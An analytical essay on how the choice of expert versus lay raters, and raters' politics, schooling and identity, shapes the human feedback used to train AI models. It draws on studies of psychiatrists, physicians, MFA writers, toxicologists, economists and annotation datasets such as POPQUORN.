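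The doctors all had the same facts about the patient, so their disagreement looks like a difference in values within one profession. Their advice also differed, with Democrats tending to tell the father to remove the guns and Republicans more likely to stress safe storage. A model could learn either answer as what doctors recommend. The sample was small, and Hersh and Goldenberg could not identify what caused the differences. But they found differences on the topics where they had predicted them, and not on the less political ones.

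Politics can also affect how doctors read evidence. In a study that Harvard Kennedy School summarises, conservative physicians were about five times as likely as their liberal and moderate colleagues to say they would give hydroxychloroquine to a hypothetical COVID-19 patient. Whether a drug works is a factual question, but showing everyone the same study may not settle a disagreement if some trust it more than others.

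### Selection or training?

To separate selection from training, researchers would have to measure the same people before, during and after training, and ideally compare them with similar people who chose other careers. *Partisan Polarization Has Crept Into the Doctor's Office* (Gelfand, 2025) describes the nearest evidence, a study by the political economist Woojin Kim. Kim tracked what doctors billed Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, from 1999 to 2019, and used donations to identify the party of about 309,000 of them.

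At first, Republican and Democratic doctors billed similar amounts per patient. By 2019, Republicans billed about 13% more, or $70 per patient a year. Most of the gap came from younger cohorts of Republican doctors, while older cohorts had changed little. Kim concluded that the gap mostly reflected beliefs about appropriate care, because the mix of patients and financial incentives explained little of it. For instance, recent cohorts of Republicans were more likely than Democrats to prescribe chemotherapy in the last two weeks of a patient's life.

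If doctors mostly keep the habits they start with, the split must form before or early in their careers. It could come from who enters medicine or from where they train, and Kim notes that younger Republicans and Democrats have become more segregated in medical school. If selection is responsible, a developer could reduce the tilt by recruiting a broader mix of doctors. This would probably not help if the whole profession's training is responsible, because every qualified doctor would then be likely to have the same habit.

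Legal duties are easier to attribute to the profession because they bind its members whatever their politics. In *Evaluating the Clinical Safety of LLMs* (Shah, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), four licensed therapists wrote messages about emergencies such as threats, abuse and psychosis. They chose statements that would legally oblige an American therapist to stop and consider whether to report the case or intervene. Clinicians then checked chatbots' replies for five behaviours, including naming the danger and giving specific resources. These may well be good things for a chatbot to do, but therapists' standards could include precautions that exist partly to protect therapists, and a chatbot has no duty to report and no licence to lose. All the study's raters had such duties, so it cannot show how large this effect is.

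A profession's official guidance may also differ from what its members think. *Analysis of the Political Viewpoint of Policy Statements From Professional Medical Organizations* used GPT-4 to classify 1,592 statements by six American medical organisations. A third had a political leaning, and 97.5% of those leaned liberal. Labels from a single model call for some caution, but the imbalance is large. Doctors themselves are much more politically divided. Telling medical raters to follow official guidance could therefore give their ratings a different political leaning than letting them use their own judgment.

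### Who agrees to take part

Most evidence about which professionals sign up to rate AI answers is indirect, but surveys suggest how uneven participation can be. In *Pediatric provider perspectives and practices regarding health policy discussions with families*, 58% of resident doctors responded, compared with 27% of senior doctors and nurse practitioners. The 157 respondents had a median age of 30, and 75% were Democrats and 4% Republicans. Most worked at three urban practices, which probably explains part of the partisan imbalance. Democrats were more likely to answer Hersh and Goldenberg's survey, although nothing in it suggested that it was about politics.

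Paid rating may attract different people from an unpaid survey. If it appeals most to junior or underemployed professionals, the raters would probably be more liberal than their profession as a whole, since younger doctors and lawyers are more liberal than senior ones. This is a guess, but vendors could check it easily because they already verify when and where their recruits qualified.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

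Professionals disagree about more than politics. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three US-trained psychiatrists to rate the same 360 answers to invented messages about mental health. Four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, wrote 90 answers each. The messages covered problems from suicidal thoughts to attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and varied in how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it.

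The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes going through the scales together and practising. Each then worked alone, scoring answers from 1 to 5 on eight factors without knowing which model had written them. This produced 8,640 scores.

The main measure of agreement was the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). Scores vary partly because some answers are better than others, and partly because raters judge differently. The ICC is the share of the variation that comes from the answers:

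ICC = variation between answers / (variation between answers + variation between raters + remaining variation)

An ICC of 1 means that the raters agreed exactly on the score for each answer. An ICC of 0 means that their scores for the same answer were no more alike than their scores for different answers. Values below 0.40 are commonly considered poor agreement.

The second measure, Krippendorff's alpha, compares the raters' disagreement with what would result from shuffling all the scores and dealing them out at random:

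alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

As with Cohen's kappa, 0 is the chance level. Negative values mean that the raters disagreed more than shuffled scores would.

| Factor | ICC, one rater | ICC, average of three raters | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
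| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 |
| Practical next steps | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |
| All factors together | 0.269 | 0.525 | 0.147 |

The psychiatrists agreed least about boundaries, meaning how clearly an answer explained the AI's limits and told the user when to seek professional help. Psychiatrist A's scores averaged 3.82 and psychiatrist C's averaged 2.13. C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, including 163 of the 170 answers that A gave a 4.

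In a later interview, C explained that a high score required the answer to state that it came from an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the answer did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The scale allows both readings. It defines a 4 as a clear statement of the AI's role plus a referral where warranted, and a 2 as no disclaimer and overstepping into diagnosis or treatment. An answer that recommends a therapist but never mentions being an AI fits neither description. So the wording probably widened the gap between their scores, although A and C also had different ideas about what an AI owes its users. Averaging their scores gives a 3, which the scale defines as a partial disclaimer in a slightly too directive answer, though neither psychiatrist saw the answer that way.

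In interviews, the three psychiatrists described different clinical outlooks. Psychiatrist A first asked whether an answer could hurt someone, passed most answers that avoided harm, and gave the highest scores, averaging 4.19. Psychiatrist B, who averaged 3.76, cared most about whether the user would seek help, and worried that a safe but cold reply might make someone close the chat. B also said, "There's no blood test for a good response." Psychiatrist C, who averaged 3.64, paid most attention to culture, because a reply that suits one community may be wrong for another.

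Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement comes from coherent clinical philosophies that better measurement would not reconcile. The pattern of scores on boundaries supports this, but the psychiatrists gave their reasons after rating, and people can make their past decisions sound more principled than they were. One part of the argument fails because the researchers treat C's high scores on the harm factors as a sign that C saw more danger, when a 5 on those scales means no foreseeable harm.

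The psychiatrists disagreed most about answers on hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, with an average deviation of 0.60 points for each on a five-point scale. Self-harm followed at 0.57, and ADHD was lowest at 0.46. The 0.14-point difference between suicidal thoughts and ADHD is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. The disagreement is still troubling in cases where a bad answer could contribute to a death.

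With only three raters, one person's strictness can dominate a result, as C's did on boundaries. The paper's margins of error are narrow because the psychiatrists scored many answers, but they don't indicate how three other psychiatrists would have scored the same answers. Jafari and colleagues present the study as proof that such disagreement can occur, and they call for replication. Each psychiatrist also scored each answer only once, so the study doesn't measure how consistent each one's own scoring was.

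The results also apply less directly to reward models than the paper suggests. Both measures count a constant difference in strictness as disagreement. If A gave every answer a 4 and C gave every answer a 2, neither would prefer any answer to another, so a reward model trained on comparisons would learn nothing from the difference. Strictness matters when developers use the scores themselves, for example to decide whether an answer is safe enough. In comparisons, C's standard would matter mainly when only one of the two answers included a statement that it came from an AI.

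### Why other clinicians agreed more

OpenAI reported agreement rates that look much better in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). More than 170 clinicians, from a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who had practised in 60 countries, wrote ideal answers, rated responses or gave advice. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 answers about serious mental health situations. Clinicians agreed 71–77% of the time on whether an answer was desirable or undesirable.

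These percentages include agreement by chance, so they are not comparable with an ICC. If two clinicians each call half the answers desirable, they will agree 50% of the time even if they are guessing. Correcting for this turns 71% into (0.71 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.42, and 77% into 0.54. If they each call 80% desirable, chance produces 68% agreement, and the corrected figures fall to 0.09 and 0.28. OpenAI calls the reliability "fair" but does not report what share of answers the clinicians called desirable, so they may have agreed moderately well or barely more than chance. InstructGPT's freelance raters had agreed about as often, although their task was different.

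Some clinicians have agreed much more. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had six licensed clinicians judge 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users, many of whom were at risk of suicide. Three clinicians rated each conversation, and their alpha was 0.77. Shah and colleagues' three experts reached 0.775 on a similar measure when they marked five behaviours as present or absent.

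Bentley and colleagues' clinicians all worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the test. They trained together on a form with 30 specific items and received feedback after each batch of 30 conversations. The conversations ranged from good to dangerous, which makes agreement easier than when most answers are similar in quality. The rubric also specified how to rate the point that divided A and C, since it counted failing to remind the user that the chatbot is an AI as suboptimal but not dangerous.

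Detailed instructions can thus lead people who might otherwise disagree to agree, but some disagreement remains, as it did among PRBench's experts. All three clinicians chose the same rating only about 75% of the time, and when two of them differed, most often one chose "best practice" and the other "high potential for harm".

### What more raters would fix

If a developer had hired only psychiatrist A, most of the answers would have received a passing grade for boundaries. With only C, nearly all would have failed, and a model trained to earn C's approval would keep reminding users that it is an AI. The developer could truthfully describe either model as trained by a psychiatrist. In a small pool, the raters' personal outlooks can matter as much as the norms of their profession.

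Hiring more psychiatrists would help with this. If one rater's reliability is r, the reliability of an average of k similar raters is

k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

This is how a reliability of 0.269 for one psychiatrist becomes 0.525 for three. By the same formula, reaching 0.75, the usual threshold for excellent reliability, would take 9 psychiatrists for all factors together and 32 for boundaries. These estimates are rough because they are based on how much only three people differed. A larger pool would show what the average psychiatrist thinks, though A and C would still disagree.

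It would not remove a tilt that the whole pool shares. A rater's score for an answer has three parts:

score = target population's average + pool's tilt + rater's personal difference

Personal differences tend to cancel out as the pool grows, since some raters are stricter than their colleagues and others more lenient. If these differences are typically s points, they typically shift the average of n raters by s/√n points. Adding raters doesn't change the tilt they share.

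In an invented example, users rate an answer 3.0 on average, psychiatrists rate it 3.5 on average, and individual psychiatrists typically differ from their profession's average by 0.9 points.

| Psychiatrists in the pool | Typical error from personal differences | Shared tilt |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 30 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| 300 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

The average from three psychiatrists could easily be 3.0 or 4.0 by luck, while the average from 300 would almost certainly be close to 3.5. If the extra half point reflects something psychiatrists know and users do not, the developer has a better score than users could have given. If it reflects a professional norm that users would reject even with the same facts, the developer has a precise measurement of the wrong group's preference.

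The same applies to who signs up. The average rating from three hundred psychiatrists recruited through one vendor will approach the average for all psychiatrists who work for that vendor, which may differ from the average for the profession. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to declare their clinical outlook before they start, so that developers can separate ratings by outlook instead of averaging them. This would show how opinion divides within the pool but, as with PRBench's second reviewers, it would not reveal a norm that everyone in the pool shares. A high ICC would not reveal one either, because the ICC compares raters only with one another.

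## Where do professionals and lay people judge the same thing differently?

A norm that a whole profession shares becomes visible only when people outside the profession judge the same answers. Researchers have compared professionals' judgments with lay people's on fiction, medical advice, chemical risks and economic policy, and have often found large differences. It is harder to tell how much of each difference comes from knowledge and how much from values.

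### Telling a skill gap from a value gap

The most direct test is to give lay people the relevant facts and ask them again. Suppose that 80% of doctors but only 20% of lay raters want the antidepressant answer to send the user back to her prescriber first. Someone then explains withdrawal to the lay raters, and their support rises to 40% (all three figures are invented). The gap has shrunk from 60 points to 40:

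original gap = part that closes with the facts + part that remains

Here, a difference in skill accounted for 20 points of the gap. The other 40 reflect a difference in values only if the lay raters understood and believed the explanation. Doctors may also lack facts that patients have, such as how hard it is to get an appointment with the prescriber, so a fair test would inform both groups.

Another test is to ask both groups about ends instead of means. Suppose a blood thinner would prevent 3 strokes and cause 6 serious bleeds among 100 patients. If a person considers one stroke as bad as w bleeds, the drug is worth taking when

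3 × w > 6

A doctor who would accept only one bleed to prevent one stroke (w = 1) would advise against the drug, while a patient who dreads a stroke and would accept five (w = 5) would want it. They may still agree about everything the drug does. Researchers can find out why the two disagree by asking each for this number, rather than asking only whether the patient should take the drug. If doctor and patient gave the same number but still disagreed about the drug, they would have to differ about its effects, which is a skill gap.

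Researchers have rarely used either test. They usually ask each group only once, and sometimes ask the two groups different questions. The evidence therefore has to come from the reasons people give and from cases where the gap between the groups disappears.

### What trained writers notice in AI prose

The clearest comparison on AI-written text is about fiction. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had 28 writers and three AI models imitate 50 well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. The writers came from leading American programmes for the Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the usual degree in creative writing. The models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, were all from 2024 and received the same instructions and sample passages as the writers.

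Readers then saw a human passage and an AI passage without knowing which was which. They chose the better written one or, in a separate task, the one closer to the original author's style. One group of readers was the 28 writers, who never judged their own work. The other was 516 lay readers recruited through Prolific, a website where researchers find participants. All of the lay readers had a college education.

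MFA readers preferred the human passages to the AI ones on both style (odds ratio 0.16) and quality (0.13). General readers had no clear preference on style (1.06) and favoured the AI passages on quality (1.82). Odds ratios below 1 favour the human passages, and those above 1 favour the AI.

These ratios make the preferences look stronger than they were. Each divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one, which squares the odds. If p is the share of choices that went to the AI, then

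odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)]²

A ratio of 0.13 therefore means that MFA readers chose the AI passage about 27% of the time, rather than one time in nine. The paper's percentages for its second experiment fit this formula. In that experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 living authors.

| Share of choices that went to the AI passage | MFA-trained readers | General readers |
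|---|---|---|
| Prompted AI, style | 29% | 51% |
| Prompted AI, quality | 27% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned AI, style | 74% | 80% |
| Fine-tuned AI, quality | 58% | 70% |

The two groups' quality judgments would have pushed a model in opposite directions. Under the earlier formula, with β at 0.2 and even starting odds, a model trained on the general readers' choices would write like the prompted AI about 82% of the time, compared with less than 1% for a model trained on the MFA readers' choices.

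The MFA readers also agreed with one another far more than the general readers did. On prompted AI, their kappa was 0.58 for style and 0.41 for quality, compared with 0.10 and 0.08 for the general readers, whose agreement was barely above chance. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) take such results as a reason to recruit experts in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, a companion paper with the same 28 writers and 131 general readers. Recruiting experts makes sense if the aim is consistent ratings, but people with different tastes ought to disagree about fiction.

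Part of the gap is probably a matter of skill, since trained writers seem to have noticed habits in AI prose that other readers missed or did not mind. AI-detection software flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The more machine-like the software rated a prompted passage, the less the MFA readers liked it, while the general readers were much less sensitive to this. Clichés accounted for about 16% of the effect on the MFA readers.

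Once fine-tuning had removed those habits, the MFA readers reversed their preference. Chakrabarty and Dhillon counted the majority verdict on each pair and found that the gap between experts and lay readers on quality fell from 38.7 points to 6.7, which was no longer statistically significant. In the larger study, a statistically significant 12-point gap remained. The experiment changed the text but did not teach lay readers to spot clichés, so it does not show whether lay readers who could spot them would start to dislike them or go on enjoying the passage.

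The readers' explanations suggest that values matter too. Lay readers praised passages that flowed well and were easy to follow. Experts wrote about the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives and the imagery, and marked passages down for explaining too much. One lay reader complained about the unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for them. This reader lacks a fact relevant to judging which passage sounds more like Wallace, but someone who knew all of his work could still make the same complaint when judging which passage is better.

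The experts did not always apply their own standards either. In interviews after the experiment, one writer worried about having judged mainly on readability and having picked the easier passage over the more original one. If asked what matters most in writing, this writer would say originality, but the quick comparisons had recorded a preference for readability. A developer that hires writers for their taste may get less of it than expected if the task rewards fast choices.

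The expert readers came from MFA programmes and had written the human passages themselves. They may also have preferred those passages partly because they recognised what their teachers had taught them. The study did not include professional writers who had learned their craft elsewhere, so it cannot separate skill in judging prose from the taste of American writing programmes.

In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) looked for such differences across five datasets, in which 101 readers judged 1,471 stories by people and AI. They measured 17 features of the stories, including sentence length, vocabulary, range of topics and changes in emotion. For each reader, they trained a small statistical model to predict which of two stories that reader would prefer, and recorded which features mattered most to the prediction. They then grouped readers by which features mattered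 most, without using information about the readers' backgrounds.

Most lay readers fell into a group whose choices depended on readability, sentence structure and vocabulary, while most critics and professional writers fell into one whose choices depended more on themes, rhetorical variety and emotional movement. Literature students were split between the two groups.

This fits the MFA results, but the groups read different texts. The business students in one dataset preferred the AI's writing to an average writer's film synopsis about 58% of the time, while the critics and writers in another preferred it to a story from *The New Yorker* about 2% of the time. Much of that difference could come from the quality of the human writing, so the apparent gap between the two types of reader could partly reflect differences between the datasets.

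### When therapists and users agree

*Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2025) found that therapists were no harder to please than users when an AI gave advice on mental health. The researchers took 90 questions from Counsel Chat, a public forum where licensed therapists answer users, and put them to ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama. Then 150 users and 23 licensed therapists each read three questions, with one therapist's answer and one AI answer to each. None of these readers knew that AI had written any of the answers.

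Users and therapists rated the answers on the same five points: whether each was clear, answered the question, was encouraging, was respectful, and was one they liked overall. Both groups scored the AI answers higher on every point for all three models, and the therapists also found them more acceptable professionally. The evidence from the therapists is weaker because there were so few of them, and the researchers did not test whether the two groups differed in how much they preferred the AI. Still, the therapists did not favour the style of their own profession, whereas the MFA readers may have.

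The researchers had checked all the answers by hand to make sure none was harmful. This was a sensible precaution, but it removed the answers on which therapists' training would probably have mattered most. The rating questions were also mainly about communication. None covered whether an answer encourages a habit that will keep the user anxious, which a therapist may notice even when the answer is warm and clear.

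The groups may differ more over how people should use such answers. About three quarters of the users would rather seek help from a human therapist, yet more than 40% said they were likely to use an AI for mental health questions. Only about a quarter of the therapists would recommend an AI to patients even for general information, and 70% were extremely unlikely to recommend it for the kind of advice given in therapy. This is only weak evidence that the groups' values differ, because using a tool oneself is a different decision from recommending it to a patient, and the therapists' answers could also reflect what they know about the risks.

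### Different questions for doctors and patients

A skill gap between professionals and lay people is easier to find on medical facts. In Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues' *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten lay people rated answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to the same 30 medical questions from Reddit. The physicians distinguished clearly between the models, rating ChatGPT best on accuracy, completeness and urgency, and least likely to cause harm. The lay people rated all three about equally well.

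One would expect this if lay raters cannot tell what an answer has left out. Someone who doesn't know that a symptom calls for urgent care will not notice when an answer fails to say so. The study can only suggest this, however, because the physicians rated medical quality while the lay people rated how trustworthy, understandable and useful the answers were. The lay raters were also young, averaging about 25, and half were studying for a bachelor's degree.

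The more complete and accurate the physicians considered ChatGPT's answers, the harder lay people found them to understand. Here lay people are the better judges, because patients are better placed than physicians to report whether they can follow an answer. Physician raters could reward thorough answers that many users would misread, even if they value being understood as much as lay raters do.

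*Can "AI" be a Doctor?* (Barone, Di Serio and colleagues, 2026) reports a far larger gap. Experts gave physician-written answers 5.00 out of 5 for accuracy, style and precision. Patients gave the same set of answers 2.50 for trust, 2.10 for comprehensibility and 2.30 for emotional tone. Because the two groups rated different qualities, the gap may not mean that patients disliked answers the experts admired.

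There are several reasons not to read it that way. An answer can be accurate and still hard to understand, so the experts and patients could all be right. The perfect scores are also suspicious because they do not vary on any criterion in either of the study's datasets. This would make sense if the researchers had used the physicians' answers as a fixed reference, but the paper does not say so. It describes the expert assessment as "simulated" in one place and as the work of a human panel in another.

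The paper does not give the number of raters, but the standard deviations of most expert scores match what two ratings per score would produce. For example, ratings of 1 and 5 give an average of 3.00 and a standard deviation of 2.83, and that average and standard deviation appear together several times. One score has an average of 4.00 with the same standard deviation, which is impossible on a scale from 1 to 5.

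The low patient scores also come from only one of the two datasets, a set of explanations from US government health websites. In the other, physicians replied to individual patients on a consultation site, and patients gave those replies between 4.60 and 4.70 on the same three criteria. So the study suggests at most that patients dislike being answered with an official web page, and it isn't sound evidence that physicians and patients want different things.

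### Chemicals and the size of a dose

Outside AI, researchers have compared experts and the public for decades, sometimes with more careful questions. Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic (1992), in *Intuitive Toxicology*, studied how toxicologists and lay people think about chemical risks. They spent almost a year developing a questionnaire that both groups could answer, then gave it to 170 members of the Society of Toxicology and 262 residents of Portland, Oregon. They later repeated some of the questions with several thousand other Americans.

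*Intuitive Toxicology*, by Neil (Kraus under another surname), Malmfors and Slovic, is a shorter version of the paper and gives its main results. Toxicologists hold that any substance is harmful in a large enough dose and that a tiny dose of a dangerous one may do nothing. The public tended to see chemicals as either safe or dangerous. Fewer than half of the Portland residents, and fewer than a quarter of a national sample, recognised that exposure to a cancer-causing chemical does not make a person likely to get cancer.

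This is mainly a skill gap. The survey's lay respondents understood that dose matters for prescription drugs, which people know from experience can help in small amounts and kill in large ones. Where they had the relevant knowledge, they reasoned more like toxicologists. College graduates, though, were only slightly closer to the toxicologists than other people were, so a developer that required a degree in any field would still have mostly lay raters on this subject.

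Other answers are harder to classify. About 30% of the public did not agree that a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 10 million was too small to worry about. That might seem to be a simple failure to grasp small numbers. But if everyone in a country of 300 million people faced this risk, about 30 of them would get cancer:

300,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 30

Someone can do this calculation correctly and still think that 30 cancers are worth worrying about, especially if a company profits from the exposure and the victims never agreed to it. Similarly, learning about doses would probably change the minds of some members of the public who want to reduce chemical risks at any cost, but not all of them. The survey did not explain the facts and ask again, so it cannot show how many.

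The toxicologists' judgments reflected more than the facts, since those who worked in industry considered chemicals more benign than those in universities and government did. *Intuitive toxicology II* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1995) repeated the study in Canada and found that toxicologists' technical judgments varied with their employer, gender and general outlook on the world. Toxicologists and the public differed little on one central question, whether animal tests can predict harm to humans. Both groups were divided, although the public trusted these tests much more when they showed that a chemical caused cancer.

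Toxicologists were the calmer group in these surveys, but experts on risk are not always calmer than the public. Bostrom's *Risk Perceptions* describes a 1987 US Environmental Protection Agency study in which experts placed indoor radon, a radioactive gas that can seep into houses from the ground, at the top of a list of 31 environmental problems, along with workers' exposure to chemicals. In polls from about the same time, the public ranked indoor air pollution such as radon much lower, and worried most about chemical waste and water pollution. Radon is natural and invisible, so the public may not have known about the danger or may have cared more about harm that people cause, but the rankings alone don't show which.

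### Economists and the people who lose

Sapienza and Zingales (2013) found in *Economic Experts versus Average Americans* that economists' answers on economic policy differed from the public's by an average of 35 percentage points. The economists were a panel of 41 senior professors at leading research universities, according to Chicago Booth's *Economists versus everyone else* (2013). The public sample came from random calls to landlines and mobile phones. Sapienza and Zingales asked the public 19 of the panel's questions, slightly reworded to remove jargon, and the rewording could account for a little of the gap.

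Differences in ideology and personal characteristics explained only part of the gap between economists and lay people. The gap was largest on questions where economists agreed most with one another and had published the most research, which are the questions on which they should have the most to teach. But people's answers changed little when the researchers told them what the experts thought, so the gap may not be simply one of skill.

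However, hearing a conclusion is different from learning the facts behind it. One question was whether a higher petrol tax or stricter fuel standards for cars would be the cheaper way to cut carbon emissions. Economists choose the tax because it rewards every way of using less fuel, including driving less, but a person who has heard only that economists prefer the tax has not learned this reason. Sapienza and Zingales suggest that people doubt the assumptions behind the economists' answers. A driver might suspect that the government would waste the tax revenue, and may know as much about that as an economist does.

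In WAMC's *Real Economists Study Fake Candidate* (2013), Sapienza offered an explanation based on values. Economists tend to average a policy's effects across the country, while other people may think about themselves, people they know or those who lose out. For example, the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) made many goods cheaper for Americans and created jobs at exporters, but some Americans lost their jobs to foreign competition.

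Suppose that a trade agreement affects 100 people. Ninety of them gain $100 each, and ten lose $500 each. The average effect is

(90 × $100 − 10 × $500) / 100 = $40

An economist could truthfully say that the group is $40 per person better off, and a neighbour of the ten people who lose could accept every number and still call it a bad agreement. To learn how common such disagreements are, researchers would have to show professionals and lay people the same table of gains and losses and ask whether they would accept the agreement. Without that, the 35 points are best treated as a mixture of skill and values in unknown proportions.

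For a chatbot, the difference could matter even in a factual answer. If asked whether NAFTA was good for America, a model trained by economists might start with the average gain and mention the lost jobs later, while a model trained by a broader pool of raters might reverse the order. Both answers could be accurate, so checking them for errors would not reveal the difference.

### No common direction

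Across these studies, professionals are sometimes harder to please than lay people, sometimes calmer, and sometimes more alarmed, so a developer has no single leaning to correct for.

| Subject | How professionals differ from lay people | Most likely kind of gap |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction | Prefer a distinctive voice to smooth, easy prose | Skill and value |
| Style of mental health answers | Prefer AI answers, as users do | No clear gap |
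| Quality of medical answers | Distinguish more between models | Skill |
| Small doses of chemicals | Worry less | Mostly skill, with some value |
| Indoor radon | Worry more | Unclear |
| Economic policy | Give more weight to average effects | Skill and value |

A developer that thought experts were generally too cautious might give less weight to every warning they asked for. That could improve answers that send users to a doctor for no good reason, but it would also weaken the warning about radon, where the experts probably know something the user needs to hear. Toxicologists already worry less than the public about traces of pesticide on an apple, so on that question the correction would move the model even further from the public's view.

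## Does a rater's education or identity change the labels in language datasets?

Comparisons of professionals with lay people often involve only a few dozen experts. Researchers who build language datasets have used hundreds or thousands of raters, most of them ordinary internet users. Each rater labels texts with a category or score, such as "toxic" or 4 out of 5 for politeness. Developers use these labels to train software, including filters for online comments. The datasets usually record how much schooling a rater had but seldom the rater's occupation, which makes them less useful for studying credentials.

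### A cross-section of Americans

*When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) introduced POPQUORN, a dataset of 45,000 judgments from 1,484 people. The recruitment site Prolific chose the raters to match the US population in sex, age and race, but not in education. Each of the four tasks had its own raters.

In one task, Pei and Jurgens had 262 people each score about 50 Reddit comments for offensiveness, from 1 to 5. They included many borderline comments because they expected raters' backgrounds to matter most there. They then estimated how much each characteristic affected raters' scores for the same comment. Compared with Asian raters, Black raters gave scores 0.18 points higher and Hispanic raters gave scores 0.41 points lower. People aged 60 to 64 gave scores 0.31 points higher than the youngest adults. Education made almost no difference. Compared with people who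 had only finished high school, college graduates gave scores 0.02 points lower and people with graduate degrees gave scores 0.05 points higher, and neither difference was statistically significant.

Education did seem to matter in two other tasks. In a reading test, 459 people answered questions by highlighting words in a passage. On F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that rewards finding the right words and penalises extra ones, those with graduate degrees scored 0.06 higher than those with a high school education. This is a difference in skill, since most of the questions had a right answer. In the other task, 506 people rated the politeness of work emails from 1 to 5. Both groups of graduates gave scores about 0.14 points lower than people with a high school education. Politeness has no right answer, and Pei and Jurgens connect this result with social status.

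A later study, *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026), casts doubt on these results. The original analysis had allowed for some comments being more offensive than others, but not for some raters being stricter than others. If one of the few Hispanic raters were unusually lenient, her 50 low scores would count as 50 separate pieces of evidence about Hispanic raters, even though they all came from one person. When Maurer and colleagues gave each rater a personal baseline, every significant effect on offensiveness disappeared, including those of race and age.

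The correction made the standard errors, which measure how uncertain the estimates are, about 3.6 times as large. Since uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, the 13,036 ratings were worth far fewer independent ones for this purpose:

13,036 / 3.56² ≈ 1,030

The estimates hardly changed. Black raters still gave scores 0.19 points higher, but the margin of error now ran from −0.13 to 0.50. With only 262 people, the new analysis cannot tell whether race affects these judgments. It is also inconclusive about education. The estimated difference between people with graduate degrees and people with college degrees is 0.07 points, with a margin of error from −0.12 to 0.25. A gap of half a point is therefore unlikely, but the analysis could easily have missed a gap of a fifth of a point.

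### Beliefs and identities

Raters of the same age, race and schooling may hold opposite views on free speech or racism. To measure how such views affect ratings, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts. Five of the posts were prejudiced against Black people, five were in African American English, and five contained swearwords. The raters then filled in questionnaires about their beliefs.

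On the prejudiced posts, the strongest predictor of how offensive a rater found them was the rater's score on a scale of racist beliefs, such as denying that racial inequality exists. The correlation was −0.51, so the scale accounts for about 26% (0.51 squared) of the variation between raters. Race mattered much less. Black raters gave the posts an average of 3.85 out of 5 and white raters 3.59, a difference that accounts for very roughly 1% of the variation. A second study with 173 raters and 571 posts also linked racist beliefs to lower offensiveness ratings.

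It is not very surprising that beliefs about racism predict judgments of racism, because the questionnaire and the rating task measure nearly the same thing. Sap and colleagues did not include education. A credential filter could still change such labels indirectly if it admits people with different politics. Hiring lawyers might do this, since lawyers who donate to campaigns lean left. The direction of the change would depend on the text, because more conservative raters found the prejudiced posts less toxic than other raters did but the posts in African American English more toxic.

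*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) treats the people a comment is about as having a kind of expertise in judging it. The researchers had a vendor recruit three pools of Americans: one African American, one LGBTQ, and a control pool of people in neither group. Each pool supplied five ratings for each of 25,500 news comments. The researchers had selected two thirds of these comments because the text mentioned one of the two groups.

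On average, the pools' ratings hardly differed. The control pool's odds of rating a comment as more toxic were 0.96 times those of the LGBTQ pool and 0.99 times those of the African American pool, and the second difference could easily be due to chance. The widest gap was in ratings of threats, where the control pool's odds were 0.71 times those of the African American pool. The difference was reversed for insults, which the control pool was slightly more likely to report.

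Agreement screening may have made the pools more alike. Applicants had to match Goyal and colleagues' answers on at least 75% of the screening questions, and the vendor kept those who matched best. The researchers sensibly left ambiguous examples about the two groups out of this test, but someone with an unusual idea of what counts as rude in general would still have failed.

### Sorting raters by schooling

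Al Kuwatly, Wich and Groh (2020) make the strongest claim that education matters, in *Identifying and Measuring Annotator Bias Based on Annotators' Demographic Characteristics*. They used 3,968 Wikipedia discussion comments that crowd workers had labeled as containing a personal attack or not. At least six people with a high school education or less and at least six with more schooling had labeled each comment. For each group, they trained 20 classifiers, small language models that learned to predict the group's labels.

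| Labels used for training | F1 on labels from people with high school or less | F1 on labels from people with more schooling | F1 on mixed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school or less | 0.885 | 0.861 | 0.873 |
| More than high school | 0.839 | 0.830 | 0.839 |

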